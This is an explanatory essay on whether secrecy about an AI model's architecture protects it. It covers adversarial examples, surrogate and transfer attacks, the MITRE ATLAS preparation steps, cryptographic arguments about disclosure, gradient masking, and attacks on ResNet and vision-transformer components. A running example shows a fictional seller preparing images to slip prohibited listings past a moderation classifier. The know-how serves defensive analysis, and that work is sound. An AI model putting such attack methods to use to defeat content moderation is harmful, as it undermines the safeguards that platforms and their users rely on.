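# Published Attack Research and the Secrecy of AI Model Architecture

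## Model architecture and how attackers prepare

The architecture of an AI model is its design, meaning the type, number and width of its layers and the connections between them. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn from data, publish working attacks on the common designs, often with the code. Anyone who learns which design a company uses can start from those papers. Security guidance therefore recommends that organisations limit what they disclose about their models. Kerckhoffs's principle, a much older rule in security, holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. People who follow it regard a secret design as weak protection.

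### Architecture, weights, data and product

A small image classifier might sort photographs into cats and dogs. Its input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, or 3,072 in total. The first layer slides 16 filters across the picture, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, and produces 16 maps of how strongly each filter responds at each point. The network then halves the height and width of those maps. A second layer repeats the process with 32 filters and another halving, which leaves 2,048 numbers. A last layer combines these into two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog", and the higher score decides the label. This description omits only details such as how the network treats negative values between layers, and a programmer could rebuild the network from it in a few minutes.

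The rebuilt network would sort pictures no better than chance, because the description leaves out the weights. A working model needs these as well as an architecture. They set the strength of every filter and every connection in the last layer, and this design has 9,186 of them. The developer finds their values by running labelled photographs through the network many times, and after each batch a training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Two developers who use the same architecture but train on different photographs end up with different weights.

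The training data are separate from both, and so is the product around the model. Visitors to a cat-and-dog website don't use the network directly. They upload a picture through a web page, and code shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels before it reaches the network. The site may also limit uploads per hour, and an employee may review doubtful cases. A company can publish any one of these things and keep the rest secret.

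Commercial models divide up in the same way at a larger scale. ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, has about 25 million weights, and few companies train one from scratch. Most download a version already trained on a large general collection of images, then continue training it on their own images. This second round of training is called fine-tuning, and the downloaded network is called the backbone. Models that share a basic design, such as vision transformers or residual networks like ResNet-50, form a model family.

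### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The idea is older than modern image recognition. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, trace it to work on simple spam filters in 2004, and to two groups who in 2013 independently worked out how to produce such inputs by optimisation. In the notation of Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, the attacker solves

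x* = argmax ℓ(x′; y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, and ℓ the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training changes the weights to make the loss small, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to make the loss large. The condition on the right keeps the altered input x′ close to the original. With p = ∞, the usual choice for pictures, no colour value may change by more than ε. One of the 2013 methods instead fixes the wrong label in advance and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

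To solve the problem the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, for each of the 3,072 numbers in the cat picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The simplest method takes one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x; y))

Each colour value moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back inside the permitted range after each one. For small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. That sum has 3,072 terms, which is why changes too small to see can add up to a wrong label. These methods suit pictures and sound because their values can change by tiny amounts. Text changes in whole characters or words, and an altered sentence must also keep its meaning, so attacks on language models need other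 search methods.

Computing the gradient requires both the architecture and the actual weights, because the calculation works backwards through every layer. An attacker who knows only that the classifier has 16 filters followed by 32 cannot do it.

### Levels of access and the surrogate model

Three terms describe how much an attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box access covers the range between, and their taxonomy's first example is an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Arguments about architectural secrecy mostly concern that attacker. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors have released a draft of the next edition under the same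 title, open for comment until 18 December 2026, and it still classifies attacks partly by attacker knowledge.

An attacker without the weights can work by trial and error. If the product returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Both methods take many queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, while *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 for query-based methods generally. Even the lower figure stands out on a website that expects a few uploads per customer.

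The other route avoids the target almost entirely. The attacker obtains a surrogate model, one that stands in for the target and whose weights the attacker holds, prepares the adversarial example there with full white-box access, and then uses it on the target. This is a transfer attack. The same first-order approximation shows when it should work. If u is the direction of change that the attacker computed on the surrogate, the target's loss rises by about

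ε · ⟨∇ₓ ℓ_target(x; y), u⟩

where the angle brackets mean the inner product, which is large when two directions agree and near zero when they have nothing to do with each other. A surrogate is useful, then, so far as its gradients line up with the target's. It need not match the target in any other respect. Knowing the architecture has value to the attacker if it makes that alignment easier to get.

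Architecture is only one of the things the attacker has to guess. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tried to test large technology companies' models through their public interfaces, but could not tell how to train a surrogate. They name three unknowns: the source of the training data, the architecture, and the class balance (the proportion of cats to dogs, say). Each can match the target or not, which gives eight cases, from a full match to a mismatch on all three, and an attacker without inside information does not know which case applies. In about 13,000 tests on two-class image tasks, one of them cats against dogs, mismatches in data source, balance and architecture all noticeably reduced the attacks' success.

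### The preparation steps in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. *ATLAS* numbers each technique and groups the techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as reconnaissance or staging an attack. It also rates how well established each technique is and includes case studies. Four of its entries describe how an attacker prepares for a transfer attack, and an example with an invented firm shows how they fit together.

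Pellworth runs an online marketplace for second-hand goods and uses an image classifier to check every listing photograph and block prohibited items, such as weapons. One of Pellworth's engineers writes a blog post about how the team built the classifier. They started from a ResNet-50 with publicly released weights, and the post names the release. They froze the early layers and retrained only the last few. They trained on a public image collection plus 40,000 of Pellworth's own listing photographs, and about one picture in fifty showed something prohibited. A seller who wants to get a forbidden listing past the classifier reads the post.

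Reading Pellworth's post is an example of the technique described in MITRE's *Search Open Technical Databases* (AML.T0000), in which attackers search journals, preprints and technical blogs to find out how an organisation uses AI. According to the entry, architecture matters because organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on private data, and an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate. MITRE gives blogs their own entry because it says they tend to contain more practical detail than papers, such as the frameworks a team uses and sometimes how its interface works. A related technique, AML.T0003, covers the target's own website. Pellworth's post saves the seller from having to identify the architecture by elimination from dozens of plausible image networks, many with several public sets of weights.

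The seller can now search by name for published attacks. MITRE's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* (AML.T0001) covers looking for existing work on the target's class of model, both papers that explain a successful attack and ready-made implementations of it. Knowing that the target is a ResNet-50 helps with only some attacks. It adds nothing for projected gradient descent, which runs on any network whose gradients the attacker can compute. Other published attacks exploit some feature of a single model family, and a person who does not know the target's family cannot tell which of them are worth trying.

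The seller next downloads the ResNet-50 release and the image collection. MITRE catalogues this step as AML.T0002, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which covers collecting public datasets and models that the target uses or that resemble the target's own. MITRE notes that an organisation hosting such files on its own servers gets some record of who downloaded them, but Pellworth gets none because both files are in other people's public repositories. MITRE also notes that attackers can use pieces of the production model directly to craft adversarial inputs. Pellworth kept the early layers frozen, so the seller now has exact copies of most of the network running on the marketplace. For products built on language models, the catalogue has also included AI agents' configuration files since April 2026. These files can contain an agent's standing instructions, its list of tools and sometimes passwords.

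Once the seller has the files, they build the surrogate, which ATLAS calls a proxy model. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, AML.T0005, lists three ways to get one. An attacker can train it from gathered data and models, copy the target by sending it many inputs and training on the answers, or use a public model unchanged. Copying requires access to the target and risks notice; at Pellworth it would mean uploading thousands of listings. The blog post makes copying unnecessary because the seller can fine-tune the same release in the same way, on the same public collection, with one prohibited picture in fifty. The seller lacks only the 40,000 private photographs and the weights of the last few layers. The seller does all of this on their own computer, where Pellworth cannot see or stop it.

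MITRE lists the attack itself separately, as *Black-Box Transfer* (AML.T0043.002). The attacker optimises an input on one or more surrogate models and relies on it also working on the target if the models are similar enough.

### What each disclosed fact is worth

Some facts in the blog post are more useful to an attacker than others. Arakelyan and colleagues studied a situation very close to Pellworth's. They described a model by its dataset, its weights, the public backbone underneath it, and the mode and depth of its fine-tuning, then varied how much of this the attacker knew. They trained 352 image models from 21 families of backbone and tried attacks across about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. Knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing all the other facts together. They also tried a deliberately crude attack that uses only the public backbone,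 with no knowledge of the target's labels or training data. It alters a picture to push its internal representation as far as possible from that of the original. This attack generally did better than surrogates built on partial knowledge of the fine-tuning. This evidence suggests that the engineer gave away most of what mattered by naming the release, and that the details about data and class balance added relatively little.

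Research on speech recognition has produced similar results. Nafez and colleagues observed that many organisations fine-tune a public speech model, keep the result private and rely on that privacy for protection. They prepared barely perceptible noise using only the public model, without querying the private one. Across three languages and four public models, the noise raised the fine-tuned systems' average word error rate (the number of transcription errors relative to the number of words spoken) from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), a study of models that read recordings of brain activity, adds that many private models can be built on one public model, and treats the weakness as a shared risk that starts with the public release.

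Naming a public release reveals both an architecture and a set of weights. The weights seem to account for much of these results, so the results don't measure the value of the architecture alone. If Pellworth had trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and said so, the seller would have learned the design but would still have had to find gradients that align with Pellworth's.

It is less clear how well a surrogate with the wrong architecture would work. Alecci and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between architectures. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) used public foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) to attack systems for tasks such as captioning images. It reports substantial transfer even when the image-processing part of the surrogate had a different architecture from the target's. A high average success rate also doesn't guarantee success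 on a given try, which matters to a seller whose account closes after a single blocked upload. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model.

### Three separate questions

Should Pellworth's engineer have kept quiet? People who argue about such cases often run three questions together.

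Testing whether knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker requires comparing two attackers who differ only in whether they know it. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks does not isolate the effect of that knowledge, because the white-box attacker also has the weights. An experiment that reveals the model's name has the same problem if the weights are public, because the attacker can then get them.

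Keeping a model's architecture secret takes more than not publishing it. The model's answers, its response times, or files inside a phone app may reveal the design, and a popular design is easy to guess.

A company that says nothing about its models makes it harder for outside researchers to find faults before an attacker does, and harder for customers to judge what they are buying. The effort spent keeping the architecture secret might also do more good elsewhere, for instance in training the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

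Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. How useful an architecture is to attackers doesn't determine how hard it is to hide. If Pellworth deletes the post, its classifier will still run on the same public layers, and a seller who tries the most popular image models one by one may reach ResNet-50 fairly soon.

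## Theoretical arguments about keeping a design secret

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

The argument against secret designs began as military advice. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883), a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, complained that French military teachers recommended ciphers that a codebreaker with a little experience could solve in under an hour. He recounted that during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to decipher it without the key, and he succeeded within a few hours.

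Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. It must be unbreakable in practice, even if not in mathematical theory. It must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The cipher must also work by telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use. People now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" he meant keeping the tables, codebooks and machines secret, and he assumed that the key would stay secret.

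Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. An army's cipher passes through many hands, and he wrote that even if every clerk was honest, any battle involving one of the holders could expose it. The need for secrecy also limited the cipher's use, in effect, to commanders in chief. Replacing the system was difficult too, because generals spread across a country cannot change their conventions at will, as two friends can. He thought changing a key was easier, though he warned against counting on even that in the middle of a long campaign.

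The enemy also had few possible designs to consider. Kerckhoffs sorted ciphers into three methods: rearranging the letters, substituting other letters or signs for them, and replacing syllables, words or phrases with numbers or groups of letters. Inventors produced many variations, but one procedure broke every simple substitution, whatever signs it used. An enemy could also often identify the method from the intercepted text. About one letter in five in French is an E, so if E is still the most common letter in a message, the sender has probably just rearranged the text. Kerckhoffs applied his rule even to a device he admired, an Austrian colonel's improved grille, which is a metal plate with holes that fixes the order of the letters. He thought it might be unbreakable, but he rejected it, mainly because it required secrecy.

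Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach the chosen method openly, and to teach officers how to break ciphers so that they would stop making the mistakes that expose keys. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe therefore treat his essay as an early defence of publishing attack research. They add that people who quote the second requirement often forget that the third requires keys to be replaceable.

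Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the principle into the mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". It defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations of messages, one for each key, each with a probability. The enemy knows the whole set and the probabilities, but not which key is in use. Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know the system. He replied that the enemy's uncertainty about the type of cipher can count as part of the key. He also argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

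### Counting the uncertainty in bits

Shannon's first answer gives a way to measure how much uncertainty a secret design adds. If n options are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible alphabets (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), or about 88 bits of uncertainty. Not knowing which of three equally likely types of cipher was used adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

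Shannon also estimated how much intercepted text a codebreaker needs before only one solution fits. The number of letters is roughly the size of the key, in decimal digits, divided by the redundancy of the language, which is about 0.7 digits per letter for English. Hiding which of three equally likely cipher types was used, if their keys are of similar size, effectively adds log₁₀ 3, or 0.48 digits, to the key. The codebreaker would therefore need only about 0.7 more letters of intercepted text.

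The same sum works for an AI model. Suppose a seller who wants to fool Pellworth's image classifier has never seen the engineer's blog post and thinks 64 architectures equally plausible. The uncertainty is

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

Someone who tries the 64 architectures in random order finds the right one after about 32 attempts on average. An ordinary modern cipher key has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so finding it the same way would take about five trillion years on average, even at a billion billion attempts per second.

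The figure of 64 is a guess, but the result depends only on its logarithm, so even a thousand plausible architectures would give about 10 bits. The uncertainty is lower if some designs are more popular than others. If there is an even chance that Pellworth uses ResNet-50 and the other 63 designs share the rest equally, the uncertainty falls to about 4 bits, and the seller's first guess is right half the time.

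An unusual design could in theory carry many more bits. Thirty layers, each with one of eight possible widths, give 90 bits. However, most of those bits may provide no protection, because the seller doesn't need to get every width right. A cipher key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, but a surrogate with slightly wrong widths may still have gradients that align well with the target's.

Counting bits also leaves out the effort and risk of each guess. A codebreaker can test keys unnoticed on a private computer, but the seller has to build a surrogate, prepare a picture on it and upload the picture to Pellworth, which may close the account if the picture fails. Losing thirty accounts could deter a small-time seller, even though the equivalent number of bits looks trivial. A more skilled attacker could risk fewer accounts by preparing one picture on several surrogates at once.

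### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

An attacker facing a cipher with a 128-bit key and 64 possible designs has 134 bits of uncertainty. Publishing the design leaves 128 bits, so the designer gives up almost no security and lets any cryptographer examine the design for flaws. The argument for openness is strong here because the cipher's security depends on the key.

A deployed model usually has no equivalent of a secret key. When Pellworth publishes its architecture, it gives up 6 bits of secrecy and has no 128-bit key to protect it. Kerckhoffs's principle supports calling those 6 bits a poor foundation for security, but it doesn't show that they are worthless. People who cite it against any company that keeps quiet about its models are claiming more than the principle supports.

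A model's weights would serve poorly as the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions that a secret in a defence should generally meet. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Replacing the weights means retraining the model, and the model's answers depend on the weights and so carry information about them. A new cipher key also makes everything an attacker knew about the old one useless, whereas new weights may not stop a transfer attack. Such an attack doesn't need the target's weights, so an image that fooled the old model may well fool the retrained one.

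A model's architecture is no better as a secret, because replacing it also requires a new round of training and outsiders can sometimes recover it from the model's behaviour. Researchers have measured the cost of recovering it in experiments.

Some systems do contain a secret that resembles a key. Carlini and colleagues allow a system to keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, provided the attacker may know their distribution. They do not accept a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Even fresh randomness protects a classifier less than a key protects a message. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard attack, which averages the gradient over many random draws and follows the average.

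Keys have another advantage, according to *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. A designer can calculate how much work it takes to guess a randomly generated key, but nobody can predict how hard an adversary will find it to guess an algorithm. The 6-bit figure above has this weakness because it rests on an assumption about what the seller considers plausible. The post also explains why armed forces keep designs and plans secret. A navy cannot encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the route. A company with a deployed model is partly in the same position, though it also has measures that don't depend on secrecy, such as training the model on adversarial examples.

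### Swire's model of disclosure

The troopship post was a reply to Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain why cryptographers reject security through obscurity while soldiers believe that "loose lips sink ships". Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and it can help defenders by alerting more of them to the weakness and teaching them how to fix it. Swire combined the two effects in a matrix and gave each combination a name.

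| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Swire argues that the value of secrecy depends largely on how closely each attack resembles a first attack. An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a pit that a homeowner has covered with leaves. The first burglar falls in, but if he survives and tells his friends, they walk round it. The pit stays useful if attacks are rare, if burglars learn little from them, if burglars don't talk to one another, or if the homeowner digs new pits between attacks. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that Swire ranked such factors only as high or low, without numbers. They can still be applied to a hosted model, which runs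 on a company's servers and which anyone may query.

Attackers can try many attacks on such a model with little effort. Query limits reduce the number, and so does Pellworth's habit of closing accounts, which also makes each attempt more like a first one. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), a reply to Swire, however, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that "attack" covers both studying a program for weaknesses and striking a machine on a network. Researchers usually study a copy that they control completely and can run as often as they want, so hidden traps in it don't hurt them. Aitel named web applications as one of the few exceptions, because they run on somebody else's computer.

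A hosted model belongs with the exceptions as long as its weights stay on the company's servers. A surrogate changes that, because the attacker can practise on it unseen. The blog post makes a good surrogate easier to build, so most of the seller's failed attempts may happen off Pellworth's servers.

How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on what the service returns. When a listing is blocked, the seller learns only that one picture failed, while a numerical score would also show how close it came to passing. Neither response identifies the network, though an attacker may be able to work it out from many responses. Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which can film a burglar without the burglar finding out. Pellworth's equivalent of the camera might be a rule that flags accounts for uploading long runs of nearly identical pictures. By Swire's reasoning, the company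 gains more from keeping that rule secret than from hiding the name of its network, because the seller sees the classifier's decision on every upload but need not learn of the flag until Pellworth acts on it.

Attackers can also share what they learn, which weakens the case for secrecy. "Pellworth uses ResNet-50" fits in a forum post, and one seller can pass a successful picture to another. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that such sharing matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with flaws whose details had limited circulation. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Disclosing an architecture could have a much smaller effect, because it only tells attackers where to start, while a flaw is something they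 can exploit directly.

The last factor, the defender's ability to change the defence, is mixed. Unlike a maker of packaged software, Pellworth can replace its model on its own servers without asking customers to install an update. But a new architecture has to be trained and tested, which takes much longer than the few seconds needed to reset a password. If Pellworth fine-tunes the same public release again, most of the pits will probably stay where they were, given how much the backbone alone helped attackers in Arakelyan and colleagues' tests.

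A model that anyone can use therefore looks much like the firewalls, mass-market software and encryption that Swire used as examples of weak secrecy. A model with a few identified customers, who would lose something valuable if they lost access, is closer to the military case.

Swire also argued that openness can strengthen a defence over time, even if it weakens it at first, because attacks and outside experts expose faults and give owners a reason to improve their systems. In the 2001 draft, Swire added that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society. A company's preference for secrecy is therefore weak evidence that the secrecy protects anyone.

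### Whether publishing AI research helps attackers more

For AI, Swire's matrix leaves open the hard question of how much defenders can do with what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) took up this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after a dispute about the language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Others who released similar models justified doing so with arguments from computer security, including that obscurity doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that those arguments suit software flaws, and that AI researchers cannot assume they also apply to AI.

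In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication adds little if attackers could discover the same thing themselves or learn it from each other, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to find it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. An insight helps highly capable attackers who couldn't quite have reached it alone, code helps less capable ones, and model weights help people who cannot afford the training.

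The same reasoning applies to a company's disclosure of its architecture, although Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss that case. An expert team could probably identify Pellworth's ResNet-50 without the blog post, and a seller who cannot run published attack code gains nothing from knowing the network's name. The post is most useful to a seller who can run the code but couldn't identify the network. Attack papers and architectural disclosures are therefore each more useful to such a seller when the other is available.

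The framework's factors on the defenders' side are whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws score well because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication in which a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

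Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They limited this claim to security, leaving out the other benefits of open research. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

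That reason has little force for attacks on an image classifier, because the weakness is in software that its owner can replace centrally. But under their framework, it also matters whether a superficial change can remove the weakness or whether it lies in the fundamentals of the system. For adversarial examples, that depends on how well defences have held up. Publishing attacks on common architectures would look like reporting software flaws if there were a reliable patch, but without one it looks more like publishing the paper on master keys.

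### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

Researchers in adversarial machine learning adopted Kerckhoffs's principle as a rule for testing defences. Carlini and colleagues told authors to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, and wrote that it is not reasonable to assume the defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

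The designer of a defence must show that no attack works, and ordinary testing cannot do that. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searches for that input deliberately. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked for adaptive attacks, which researchers design against the specific defence being tested. They saw very little value in results against attackers who don't know that the defence exists.

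A defence that hides gradients can look strong without being so. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten before its first layer. A very small change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the loss stays flat and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow and fails. But pictures that fool the network still exist, because a change of a few units still moves many values to a different multiple of ten. The attacker's only new problem is finding which changes to make.

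Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking and list ways round it. An attacker can recover useful gradients by querying the model and observing its labels, or by using a different loss function, as Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018. The 2018 work also introduced a method for handling steps such as rounding. The attacker runs the picture through the real classifier, including the rounding, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For many steps that clean up an input, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing. Much like a secret architecture, the defence hid information that the attack used but left the weakness in place.

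After that work, more researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. By Tramèr and colleagues' account, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, in most cases reducing the defended model's accuracy to that of a baseline model. They sent their results to the teams that had developed the defences. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer the first message.

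One of the thirteen defences hid its gradients deliberately. In each layer it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input could alter which values were kept and make the output jump. Others combined several components, and a successful attack often needed to defeat only one or two of them. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adversarial training alone resisted attacks better than many combinations of it with these defences, although many authors had claimed that their defence worked better together with adversarial training.

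Breaking thirteen out of thirteen defences does not show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that each illustrated a different idea. They did choose the papers before they knew the results, and they reported every result. They also acknowledged that some of the underlying techniques might improve robustness in another form. Still, most of these defences had withstood their designers' own attacks, and peer reviewers had accepted the papers. Unpublished defences that companies rely on have usually received less scrutiny.

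The same experiments also give some support to secrecy. Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by looking for likely weak points in the paper and source code, and no single attack strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Many of the original authors had made the mistake of testing their own defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. Details of a defence clearly helped the attackers, so withholding them would have made the attacks harder. The experiments don't show how much of that advantage came from knowing the architecture, because Tramèr and colleagues also had the weights.

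## Published attacks on particular model families and their reuse

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, designing a separate attack for each. Other researchers look for a weakness in a component that a whole model family shares. A seller who has learned from Pellworth's blog post that the marketplace uses a ResNet-50 would search for this second kind of research.

### What an attack paper contains

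An attack paper shows that the attack is possible, which saves the reader from spending weeks on a weakness that may not exist. It usually names the component responsible and the conditions the attack needs, and it often comes with code. *Paper2Skill* (2026), a system that converts attack papers on language models into reusable test records, stores much the same information: how the target fails, which part is exposed, the preconditions and the steps. Its instructions call for preconditions that a tester can check. "LLMs trust authority" is too vague, but a tester can check whether a model reads outside documents containing citations before it answers.

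A seller could use the preconditions to decide whether a paper applies to Pellworth. Some concern the model's design. Keeping the architecture secret does little to hide the others, which concern the model's weights or how the company runs it.

### Residual networks and skip connections

A residual network such as ResNet-50 is a stack of blocks. Each block transforms its input z and then adds the original input back to the result:

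zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

The residual module computes f, and the skip connection carries zᵢ around it unchanged. Skip connections preserve simple features of the picture and let designers build much deeper networks.

They also give the gradient two ways back through every block. For three blocks, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂z₀ = ∂ℓ/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

where f′ is the derivative of a module. Multiplying out the brackets produces eight terms, one for each route back through the three blocks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, multiplied each f′ by a number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a route through one module counts for half as much as before, and the route through all three counts for an eighth. The attack then proceeds as usual, with no extra computation.

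The change makes adversarial examples transfer better. In a first test on the small network ResNet-18, skipping the last two modules raised the success rate against another network, VGG19, from 52.5 to 62.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues believe skip connections expose simple features that different networks share. A follow-up, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), again used examples made on ResNet-18 against VGG19 and drew the same conclusion.

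The main experiment used eight surrogates: five ResNets and three DenseNets, a related design with many more skip connections. The team took 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and changed no colour value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Any wrong label counted as a success. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, ordinary projected gradient descent fooled two other networks, VGG19 on 45 per cent of the pictures and Inception V3 on 27 per cent. The new method raised these figures to 80 and 57 per cent. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the new method reached 83 and 65 per cent.

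The targets might have mislabelled some of these pictures even without the attack, because the team required only the surrogates to classify the originals correctly. That would affect both methods equally. A fairer measure of the paper's contribution is the comparison with the best earlier transfer method, which reached 74 and 54 per cent from ResNet-152. The new method improved on that by only a few points, but when combined with two earlier methods on DenseNet-201, it fooled VGG19 on 93 per cent of pictures and Inception V3 on 86 per cent.

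VGG19 and Inception V3 have no skip connections, but the attack needs them only in the surrogate, which the attacker chooses. The attacker therefore doesn't need the target's weights or architecture, or even the name of its model family. The best value of γ also depends mainly on the surrogate, and an attacker can find it by testing examples made on one downloaded network against another. Even if Pellworth had published nothing, the seller could still have downloaded a DenseNet and started work. Knowing the target might help the seller choose a better surrogate, depending on transfer rates between architectures.

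### Vision transformers and attention

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then use a mechanism called attention to mix information between tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and combines them as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses those weights to average the values.

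In a transformer, one patch can influence the whole picture in a single layer. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, which slides small filters across the picture, a patch at first affects only its surroundings. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker can use the transformer patch's wider influence. In trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another. If the attacker alters a patch so that its key moves towards the queries, that key can become the best match for most of them, and the other patches then contribute little to the result.

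Training makes this easier, because large weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys amplify small changes. The largest amplification in the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, was about 0.8 before training and 61 after.

Ordinary attacks had mostly missed the weakness. When the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens, its output hardly responds to small changes in its input, so little of the gradient passes through it. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Projected gradient descent therefore mainly changed the values and had little effect on the attention weights. This resembles gradient masking, except that nobody designed it as a defence. The team overcame the problem by adding the raw attention scores, taken before the softmax, to the quantity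 that the attacker maximises.

They tested the attention attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing a patch in the top left corner that covered about 0.5 per cent of each picture. ViT-B normally labelled 85 per cent of the pictures correctly. A strong conventional attack cut this to 3.1 per cent, and the attention attack cut it to 0.1 per cent. ResNet-50 still labelled 49 per cent correctly under the conventional attack, though a patch in the centre might have lowered its accuracy further.

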